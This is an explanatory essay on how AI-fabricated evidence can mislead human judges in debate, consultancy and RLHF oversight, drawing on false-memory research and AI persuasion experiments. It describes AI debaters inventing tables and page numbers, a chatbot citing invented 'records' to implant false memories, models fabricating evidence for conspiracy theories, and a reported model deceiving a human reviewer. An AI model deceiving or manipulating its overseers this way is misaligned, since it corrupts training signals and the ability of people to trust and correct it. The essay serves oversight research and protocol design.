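# Can fabricated AI evidence mislead the human judges who oversee AI?

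## Human judges in AI oversight and how false evidence can mislead them

Developers train AI systems partly on human verdicts. People compare or score a model's answers, and training adjusts the model towards the answers they preferred. In the common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the human scores and then supplies scores in their place, because human scoring is slow and expensive. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. That ability becomes doubtful once a model's knowledge of a subject exceeds that of the people checking it, and several proposed remedies use more AI to help them. For instance, two systems might argue in front of a person, whose decision is then used to train both.

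In AI oversight, a human judge still makes the final decision after reading arguments and evidence that an AI produced. If fabricated evidence can mislead the judge, and if the mistake persists after the evidence is shown to be false, the judge's verdicts are less reliable than they seem, and so is any system developers train on them.

The *judge* is the person who gives the verdict, though in some experiments another model does this. Verdicts become a *training signal* when developers use them to reward or penalise a model during training. *Scalable oversight* is the set of methods people use to supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check unaided. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production, so the evidence about these methods comes from theory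 and experiments.

### When the model knows more than the judge

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules. People often cannot explain their intuitions, but they can usually say whether one particular outcome is better than another. Developers therefore ask people many such questions and train AI on the answers.

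How well this works depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. In still harder tasks, a person cannot judge the answer even after seeing it, because the flaw is too subtle or the explanation too long. Code is an everyday example. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda, describes judges who read a program and cannot tell whether or how it will run.

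Training rewards whatever the judge approves, even when the judge is mistaken. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. This can happen without anyone intending it. According to Irving and Askell, a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from what people call the best answer.

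### Debate and consultancy, turn by turn

Suppose an AI summarises a drug trial and reports that the drug kept patients out of hospital. A judge must decide whether the summary is accurate. The judge has not read the long trial report, but two AI debaters have. In the report, 18% of patients on the drug and 19% on placebo went into hospital, which is no real difference. The debater defending the summary shows the judge a fabricated results table, laid out like those in the report, that gives 11% for the drug and 19% for placebo.

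*Debate* is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. In the original version, by Irving and colleagues, both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and might be told, for example, to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing. One side's win is the other side's loss, and each system is trained to win more often. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

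In their example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument and doesn't need a full list of each place's merits. If both debaters are strong and each has picked its best available point, this line represents all the arguments they left out.

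Michael and colleagues turned the game into an experiment with human judges and, in its main part, human debaters standing in for future AI. The question concerned a short story that only the debaters could read. The experimenters assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. A session ran as follows:

1. The judge read the question and recorded a starting probability for each answer.
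2. Both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, neither seeing the other's.
3. The judge commented or asked questions and updated the probabilities, and each debater replied in turn, with up to 750 characters per speech, of which 250 could be quotation from the story.
4. The third step repeated until the judge chose to stop.

The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who stopped at 80% on the right answer scored about −0.32, and one who stopped at 80% on the wrong answer scored about −2.32. The formula rewards judges for reporting the probabilities they believe and deducts points for taking longer, which also has a downside for a real overseer.

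In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. In the experiment, the consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. It received twice as much space as a debater, so that the judge saw as much text per round as in a debate. The judge again decided when to stop. In the drug trial example, the consultant would show the invented table with no opponent to point out that it was invented. If the judge asked which page the table came from, the consultant would give a false page number.

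Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, since an ordinary model is presumably right more than half the time and is not told to defend falsehoods. Still, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. Debate, however, has been the predominant protocol in research.

### The claim that lying is harder than refuting

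Irving and colleagues claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the claim holds, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They describe the claim as empirical and say it has to be tested in each setting.

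The theoretical support for debate comes from an analogy with computation. Suppose a judge who can add, and can test one number at a time for primality, must decide how many prime numbers lie below some enormous limit. The first debater states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the overall total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the second debater says which. The first debater then splits that half, and so on. After *n* splits, a range of 2ⁿ numbers shrinks to a single number, which the judge tests to find out who lied. With perfect play and a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. A judge of the same power who checks answers directly can settle only problems in NP,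 which computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

The argument depends on its last step, where the judge checks something personally. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the material debaters reveal "cannot be a lie". They give the example of a coin that the debaters have seen and the judge never will, where arguing cannot settle whether it landed heads. In their own experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, uncovering one pixel at a time for a machine judge. The experiment met their condition because the dishonest program could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% with six pixels chosen in debate. Michael and colleagues gave their judges the same protection by using software that highlighted verbatim quotations from the story, so a debater could quote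 selectively but could not forge a quotation.

*Fabricated evidence*, which such safeguards exclude, is a quotation, source, figure, image or record that someone has invented or altered. It differs from true evidence that a debater has selected or slanted. A debater who shows the one real table in which the drug did well, perhaps for patients under fifty, is slanting the evidence, while the debater with the 11% table is fabricating it. If the judge can open the trial report at the right page, fabrication is a poor strategy because the opponent can win by showing that the table isn't there. If the judge sees only what the debaters choose to show, "that table is not in the report" is one more assertion, and the judge has to guess who is right. Most of the original optimism about debate therefore applies to settings where the protocol designer has given judges a way to check the evidence. Deception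 aimed at reviewers has also occurred in practice. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which a model used deception on a real human reviewer, who caught it and refused, and no real-world harm resulted.

Human judges can be misled even when the evidence is authentic. Earlier human studies at OpenAI, which UK AISI cites, found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or long arguments whose flaw was too hard to find. But when debaters use these tactics, the judge still has authentic evidence to go back to.

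### What the claim assumes about people

Irving and Askell responded to the 2018 debate proposal, which Irving had co-written, by arguing that whether the honest debater wins depends on how people reason, which only experiments on people can settle. In their view, a judge who is biased but willing to adjust does better with the honest debater's help than unaided. But a judge with too much confirmation bias might accept misleading sources of evidence and then resist the arguments showing why that evidence is wrong, in which case training would favour debaters that exploit that bias. They therefore suggest a threshold of judge ability above which debate works and below which it makes matters worse. They call the threshold an intuition and allow that it could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI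 Safety and Security* (2025) still cites the idea, but neither work locates the threshold.

They proposed testing this with people in all three roles, on questions where the experimenters know the answer, the false answer is plausible, and the judge can check at least some facts. In one of their informal trials, two debaters argued a point of theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the liar because they had misunderstood the question itself, not because the lie was clever. The honest debater never learned what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next trial, they let a judge ask questions throughout. This is an anecdote, but it is useful for anyone designing a protocol, because an honest debater can only correct a false belief if it knows the judge holds it.

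Seven years later, much of this is still an assumption. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that current protocols break a hard task into smaller ones and assume that a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. It gives the weight that one experiment deserves as an example of something hard to judge this way.

The largest organised effort described here to fill the gap is the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million and chosen 60 projects. UK AISI publishes the fund's problem statement under the heading "systematic human error". The statement assumes that the model has more expertise than the people rating it, that the quality of its outputs can be known in principle, though not necessarily at a glance, and that developers use the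 ratings to align the model. Raters have idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. The resulting errors are systematic, so they push the training signal in a consistent direction, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will not average them out.

UK AISI treats the use of human judges in AI oversight as a problem of mechanism design, which means arranging rules so that imperfect participants produce a good result. Its questions for researchers include whether to weight verdicts by the judge's confidence, whether to pool judges or let them confer, how long judges should think, and whether judges can tell which of two copies of a strong model is right when one criticises the other. These are sensible questions, but none of the eight listed under that heading concerns invented evidence or errors that persist after someone has corrected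 them.

### Three harms from one invented table

The 11% table can hurt the process in three ways. First, the judge may believe the table and wrongly rule that the summary is accurate. Second, the table can leave a false memory, which is a recollection of something that did not happen or that happened differently. Weeks later, the judge may remember reading the 11% figure in the trial report itself. Third, a belief can survive correction. The judge may accept that the debater invented the table but still think that the drug probably works. Psychologists have studied the last two effects in people for decades, mostly without AI involved.

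Either of these harms can occur without the other, so an experiment that measures only one can miss the other. The opposing debater may expose the fabricated table in time for the judge to rule correctly, but the judge may still be left with a vague impression that the drug is effective. An experiment that counts only correct verdicts would record this as a success. A judge may also rule wrongly, then see the real table the next day and drop the false belief completely, while the wrong verdict stays in the training data.

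Lasting errors matter first because judges give more than one verdict. In the mathematics of debate, the judge is a fixed function that takes in statements and returns true or false. Irving and colleagues considered memory in debaters and concluded that using information from past debates would not change optimal play. But a human judge also remembers past debates, so an error in one can affect later verdicts. Suppose the next summary concerns the same drug and correctly reports no benefit. A judge still influenced by the invented table may mark the summary as inaccurate, and training then penalises an honest answer. The honest debater cannot rebut the false evidence if it never appears in the second debate, and it need not appear there to mislead the judge.

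In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show theoretically that a correct verdict does not control what else a debate conveys, even when each report is accurate enough to pass the protocol's check. In their model, a debater maximises Φ + λΨ, where Φ represents winning, Ψ represents some further effect on what the judge learns, and λ sets how much that effect counts. The debater may use only strategies that keep its expected Φ above a threshold, so it must still perform acceptably at the stated task. In their worked case, Ψ is the number of bits of information the exchange reveals about a matter the judge was never asked to decide. Small biases in the debater's reports leave the outcome of the debate unchanged, but the information they carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The judge in the model is an algorithm, and Ψ measures what the transcript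 contains, which may be more than a person would take from it.

When verdicts are used for training, the timing of a correction also matters. Telling the judge about the invented table may improve the judge's next verdict, but it doesn't change the effect of a verdict that developers have already used. By then, they may have trained the reward model on that verdict and used the model to score many answers that no person will read, and those scores will have changed the main model. Irving and colleagues warn that the behaviour and incentives of a badly trained system are difficult to fix afterwards. To undo the damage, a developer would have to work out which verdicts the table influenced, including later ones about other summaries, remove them and train again. The developer could do this only if someone had recorded what each judge saw before each verdict.

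## Deciding what the judge may rely on from memory

A judge does not remember all of a long exchange. When the judge rules on the summary of the drug trial, some of the facts behind the verdict are on the screen, and the rest are things the judge remembers reading. A protocol's designer can influence how much the judge relies on memory, and five decades of research on false memory, along with a few recent experiments with AI, suggest keeping that reliance small.

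### How a question or a story changes what people remember

The *misinformation effect* is the distortion of a person's memory of an event by false information they receive afterwards. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, tried to produce it by changing one verb in a question. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Students asked about cars that "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 mph on average, compared with 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The real speeds affected their estimates much less. The average estimate was 37.7 mph for a staged crash at 20 mph, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two crashes at 40 mph.

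In their second experiment, Loftus and Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked 50 students about the cars' speed using the word "smashed", asked 50 using "hit", and didn't ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, without showing the film again, they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. The film contained none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group with no speed question. Nobody had told the students there was glass, and they seem to have added it themselves because it fitted a violent crash. A debater who calls a small difference in hospital admissions a "collapse" might have a similar effect on a judge without stating a false number.

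*Memory implantation* studies try to give people a memory of an entire event that never happened. The best known is the "lost in the mall" study, which Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published in 1995. They gave 24 people four stories about their childhood. Three were true stories from an older relative, and the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall at about age five, was invented. After a written booklet and two interviews, six people (25%) reported remembering at least part of the invented event. Loftus and Pickrell presented this as proof that implantation can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

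In *Lost in the mall again* (2023), Murphy, Dawson and colleagues repeated the study with 123 people and published their analysis plan in advance. Researchers who had not conducted the interviews read the transcripts and classified each memory. They found false memories in 15% of people after the written survey, 19% after the first interview and 35% after the second. The interviewers added little new information and mostly asked people to keep trying.

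Reported rates of false memories range from 0% to 65%, partly because researchers define a false memory differently. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues therefore recoded transcripts from 423 people using the same seven criteria in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (2016). The criteria included whether the person claimed to remember the event, added details beyond the suggestion and described mental images. The researchers classified 30.4% of the cases as false memories, and in another 23% the person accepted the event to some degree. The rate of false memories reached 46.1% when the suggestion contained personal details, people were asked to imagine the event, and there was no photograph.

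Imagining an event seems to make false memories of it much more likely. The systematic review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* lists an experiment about spilling a punchbowl at a wedding, in which 36% of the students who imagined the event had some false recollection of it, compared with 12% of those who only thought about it. A protocol might reasonably discourage an AI from asking a judge to picture a scene the judge can't check.

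### The dispute over what counts as a memory

The 35% figure depends on the people who classified the transcripts. When Murphy and colleagues asked participants directly, only 14% said they remembered getting lost. Another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. When the interviewers revealed that one of the four stories was false, 85% of participants correctly identified it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind* (Szojka, 2025) separates the 35% into 8% with full false memories and 27% with partial ones.

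Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reanalysed the same transcripts and concluded that the true rate might be much lower, perhaps only 4%. They looked for six core details of the invented story, such as crying and being found by an elderly woman, according to *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025). The 43 people with supposed false memories recalled an average of 1.47 of these details, even counting uncertain or altered versions. About half described something that might really have happened to them, such as getting lost somewhere else. Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* goes further, stating that none of them reported an entirely false memory.

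Defenders of the original finding reply that this test is too strict. *Still Lost in the Mall* argues that human memory is reconstructive, so a false memory could well include pieces of real events. Murphy and her colleague Ciara Greene object that one of the six details was the child's age, which nobody with a full false memory mentioned. They also object that the test gives every detail equal weight, so the name of the mall counts as much as having been lost. Both objections are reasonable, but they don't show that 35% is right. Drouin and colleagues describe another result that changed with the definition used. A study reported false memories of committing a crime in 70% of participants, but other researchers applied two established coding schemes to its transcripts and got 26% and 30%.

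The dispute matters less for an oversight protocol than for a courtroom. A judge who vaguely accepts that the trial report gave 11% will rule the same way as one who clearly remembers seeing it there. In the replication, 66% of participants either remembered the invented story or believed it without remembering it. That figure is weak evidence of how judges would behave, since the participants thought a relative had supplied the story and had no reason to doubt it. But it shows that a test for vivid false memories can miss most of the people who have accepted something false.

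### Overwriting, confusion of sources, or guessing

Psychologists have offered several explanations for these errors. One is overwriting, in which the false detail alters or replaces the original memory. Loftus and Palmer proposed a similar explanation, in which what people saw and what they learned later merge over time into a single memory, and they can't tell which part came from where.

Another explanation is source confusion, in which a person remembers the false detail but is wrong about where it came from. In the three-step version Drouin and colleagues describe, a person accepts that an event is plausible, forms a story or image of it, and then mistakes that story or image for an experience. This would explain why imagining an event makes a false memory more likely, and why false memories become more common from one interview to the next. It also fits the implantation studies better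 than overwriting does, since people who never got lost have no original memory to overwrite.

People can also give a false answer even when their memory hasn't changed. They may guess because they never noticed the detail, or go along with what the questioner seems to expect. In a later survey of the mall participants, 17% said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer.

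Loftus and Palmer saw that guessing could explain their first experiment, because a student hesitating between 30 and 40 mph might choose 40 because the question said "smashed". They asked about broken glass partly to test this. Among students with similar speed estimates, those who had read "smashed" still reported glass more often, by about 12 percentage points on average, so the verb did more than raise the estimate. The result doesn't rule out guessing, though, since a student who remembered only that someone had called the crash a smash might guess that there was glass.

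A protocol designer can act before psychologists settle this, because a single well-kept record can help in each case. If false information overwrites memory, the record gives the judge a copy of the original. If judges confuse sources, it labels each item with where it came from. If they guess, it gives them an easy way to look up the answer.

### What happens when an AI supplies the false detail

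Two experiments from the MIT Media Lab, both with Loftus as a co-author, tested whether AI can produce these errors. In the first, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. It lasted two and a half minutes, and viewers could not pause it. After a short game of Pac-Man, the researchers divided them at random into four groups of 50:

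- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The survey group filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One question asked about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.
- The scripted chatbot group answered the same questions from a chatbot that gave no feedback.
- The generative chatbot group answered them from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to confirm false answers and sometimes elaborate on them.

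The generative chatbot also pushed back when people resisted. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot in effect cited fabricated evidence, replying that this did not match "the records we have". The participant later reported seeing a tattoo, although none of the robbers had one.

Everyone then answered 25 questions about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and answered them again a week later. Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever someone answered above the midpoint on one of the five critical questions. Each percentage below is therefore the average share of the five false details that people in a group misremembered, not the share of people who misremembered any.

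| Group | Same day | One week later | Excess over control, same day | Excess over control, one week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

On the same day, the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, but the generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than either. This suggests that the increase came mostly from the feedback rather than the chat format.

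The number of false memories in the generative chatbot group stayed level over the week, as Chan and colleagues emphasise, but the number in the control group almost doubled. The excess over control, which is the best estimate of what the chatbot caused, therefore fell from 25.6 points to 16.4, or by about a third. The control group had met the false details only in the test, which asked, for example, whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. The test may have planted some of the errors that appeared a week later. If so, whoever questions a judge about disputed evidence should word the questions carefully.

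In the experiment, average confidence in false memories was also about twice as high with the generative chatbot as in the control group, at 1.02 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.475 must include zeros from people who had no false memories. The confidence score therefore partly reflects the number of false memories, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks.

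In the second experiment, reported in *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photographs. After a break, each participant saw one of four sets: the same photographs, the same photographs with 12 edited by AI, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. The edits included adding a military vehicle to a scene and changing a woman's expression. The researchers then asked about the *original* photographs, showing each with the important part covered.

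On the 12 photographs that had edited versions, people who saw the originals twice (the control group) gave wrong answers 18.9% of the time. The rate was 31.4% for edited images and 38.7% for videos made from them, which is 2.05 times the control rate. For videos of the unedited photographs it was 23.7%, not significantly above control. The evidence that editing causes errors is stronger than the evidence that turning an edited image into a video adds more. The paper lists no significant difference in false memories between the edited images and the videos made from them, but correct answers did fall significantly, from 53.9% with the images to 43.8% with the videos.

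Participants in this experiment knew that the second set was not the original, because the researchers had told them they would see "filtered" versions and the images carried a label saying that AI had enhanced them. They still mixed up the two sets. The label may have helped somewhat, but the experiment can't show how much because it had no group without one. Still, a small notice that AI has altered an item is not enough to keep a judge from confusing it with the original in memory.

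Neither experiment helps much in choosing judges who would resist these effects. Chan and colleagues found more false memories among people who knew more about AI technology and fewer among those who had used chatbots more. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found no significant relationship between false memories and scepticism towards the media and institutions.

Later work has come closer to a judge's task. In a 2025 experiment that Pataranutaporn reported in *Slip Through the Chat*, 180 people read an article. Some then got false information about it from a misleading AI summary or chatbot, while others got an honest summary, an honest chatbot or neither. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the misleading versions increased false memories and made people less confident about what they remembered correctly. This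 evidence is useful because the original was a text, but it covers only one article, and the researchers tested memory straight away.

Drouin and colleagues describe an older study that put real childhood photographs of 20 students into a picture of a hot-air balloon ride. After three interviews, ten of the students had a clear or partial memory of the ride. In a similar study with a Viking ship, eight out of 20 people formed such a memory. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports that researchers at University College Cork showed nearly 440 people deepfaked film clips, which altered about half of the participants' recollection of the film. In the pooled implantation studies, though, the highest rate came from suggestions without a photograph, so the results above don't show that pictures work better than words.

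### Whether false memories can be undone

The mall replication also tested whether its effects could be reversed. At the end of the second interview, the researchers told participants that they had invented the story, and explained why and how memory can go wrong. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, compared what people said before this explanation, just after it and three days later. Before the explanation, 52% of participants believed in the event without remembering it. Just after it, 7% believed in the event at all, and three days later 8% did. The share with a memory of the event fell more slowly, from 14% to 11% and then to 6%.

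Memories fell more slowly, but most of the people who still had one were no longer fooled. Of the 13 who still reported a memory just after the explanation, nine said they no longer believed the event had happened. Psychologists call this a *nonbelieved memory*. A judge in this position would know that the 11% table was fake and still remember seeing it in the trial report. That is fairly harmless while the judge also remembers the correction, but it could become a problem if the judge forgets the correction before the table. Greene and colleagues also found that memories people had rated as richer beforehand were more likely to persist.

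Stronger suggestion left more people with false memories, even after a correction. Greene and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Aileen Oeberst and colleagues used guided imagery, praised any details people produced and pressed them to try harder. By the third interview, 56% of the participants given this strong suggestion had false memories. The researchers then reminded them that memories can come from photographs or family stories, and explained that people partly reconstruct the past. The rate fell to 23%. With milder suggestion, it fell from 27% to 15%. After the strong suggestion, about 60% still accepted the invented event to some degree, and a year later, after a full explanation, about 25% still accepted or remembered it. Some of them may have been right, because the invented events were ordinary ones such as getting lost, and a parent could have forgotten a real case.

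These results are encouraging, but the corrections were unusually easy to believe because they came from the people who had invented the story, who had no reason to lie about inventing it. In a debate, the correction comes from an opponent who gains if the judge believes it. Even if the judge believes it, the correction may affect their beliefs about the drug differently from their memories of the table.

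### Where a judge differs from an eyewitness

An eyewitness to a robbery sees it only once. Loftus and Palmer's students, the people who watched the robbery video and those who looked through the photographs also had to answer without going back to the original. A judge who reads text can usually reread it. None of these experiments measured how much rereading helps, so the case for a fixed record is inferred from how the errors arise, but the inference is fairly safe.

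A judge may also have no original memory to distort. In the drug trial example, the judge has never read the report, so the invented table is the first version of the results they see. This is ordinary deception, and the misinformation effect can't occur until the judge has seen the real table. The effect is a risk when the judge reads a source first and an AI describes it afterwards, as in *Slip Through the Chat*.

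Debate judges also have less reason to trust what they are told. The mall participants thought the stories came from a relative, and Chan and colleagues told people they were talking to a police chatbot. A debate judge knows that one side is defending a wrong answer. This ought to make judges more careful, although the labelled photographs show that knowing about an alteration doesn't always prevent errors.

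Other differences make the judge easier to mislead. An eyewitness usually testifies about one event, while a judge may read dozens of similar exchanges in a week, with many similar figures to confuse. Chan and colleagues used a model that is now old, with a simple fixed prompt, but a model trained to win verdicts could learn which wording and repetitions best persuade its judges.

### Which verdicts depend on recall

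How much a judge has to remember varies a lot between protocols. In a short debate about a document, with both the document and the transcript open, the judge needs to remember almost nothing. In a long debate, the judge may reread the last few turns and rely on a general impression of the rest. If the judge watches a live demonstration or talks to the AI by voice, the verdict depends almost entirely on recall, which is close to the situation in the robbery video. A recording with a transcript would let the judge check what happened.

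The record has to be permanent, so that a debater can't remove a claim after the judge has read it, and easy to reread at any point before the verdict. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges lost points for asking for another round. That is a reasonable way to save time, but a designer should not similarly penalize judges for looking something up. The record also has to be unaltered, so no AI in the debate can edit it and no AI summary can replace the source. The photograph experiment illustrates the risk. People saw the original once, then a changed version, and many of them later reported the changed version as the original.

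A record like this should also show where each item came from. Even when returning to it later, the judge should see immediately whether the 11% figure came from the trial report or from a debater's message. The verdict form can also require the judge to cite the report page for each fact that decides the case. This makes the judge look up the fact, which people who are confident in a false memory have little reason to do otherwise. In the photograph experiment, people who had seen videos of edited images rated their confidence in their false memories at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the control group.

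A record can prove that a debater showed the table on Tuesday and hasn't changed it since, but not that the table is genuine. Keeping false items in view is also risky, because repeated exposure to a suggestion makes people more likely to remember it as real. A sensible compromise might be to keep an item found to be false but hide it behind a note, so that an auditor can find it and the judge doesn't reread it by accident. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement.

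An invented table from one case may still influence the judge's verdict in the next, where it is not in the file, and the record of the first case does not prevent this. Asking the judge for a page reference helps here too, because a judge who still feels that the drug works will find no evidence for it in the new file. When verdicts on related topics matter a great deal, the designer can also give the second case to someone who never saw the first.

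## Estimating how far a single AI can move a judge, and for how long

Even with a complete record, a judge may believe a false claim. The simplest way to measure that risk is to have one AI argue for one side unopposed. Debate, source checks and panels of judges are worth using only if people judge better with them than in this basic case. Most of the research concerns political opinions, which have no right answer, but a smaller part concerns factual questions, which are closer to a judge's work.

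### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI.

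One group of human persuaders consisted of the top performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy statements, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

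| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points on average. Among people who had opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups. The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change behavior, by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

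### More claims, whether or not they are true

The AI systems' messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered more. A protocol can impose similar limits, as Michael and colleagues did in their debates, but they would also restrict an AI that is arguing for the truth.

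The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These figures come from only 13 group averages, so they are weak evidence about causes. People also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

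An earlier set of experiments helps explain how training could produce such a persuader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it information about the user added less than half a point. The same instruction also made the models' claims less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

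The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The AI then sent the best-scoring reply out of at least 12. In open-weight models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had rewarded inaccuracy. Training an AI on judges' verdicts carries a similar risk.

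It is less clear whether inventing evidence helps an AI persuade. In one condition, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model given the usual instruction to use facts. However, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the condition hardly tested fabrication. The model was also arguing about political issues, where either side has plenty of true facts to cite. An AI defending a false summary of a drug trial has fewer, so an invented table would probably help it more.

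### Promoting false beliefs and correcting them

Conspiracy theories are a better test, because most of them are false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked with 2,190 Americans and argued against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by 20% on average. The AI used accurate evidence. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims checked as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

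In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same three researchers later looked for the cause of this effect by removing possible explanations one at a time. The effect persisted when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and when they presented the conversation as a debate. It weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts and arguments. So knowing that an AI has a side to defend may not protect a judge much.

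Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. They asked 3,996 Americans to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. In most of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against, a difference that was not significant. The standard version did about as well in both directions. In one conversation, the standard version used fabricated evidence to support a theory about chemtrails, and the person's confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99%.

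Arguing for the truth did produce large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

The researchers then told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting a theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at 11.0. Part of the fall came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not try to promote the theory. When it did try, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, often by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Checking each claim would therefore reduce the harm to a judge but not remove it.

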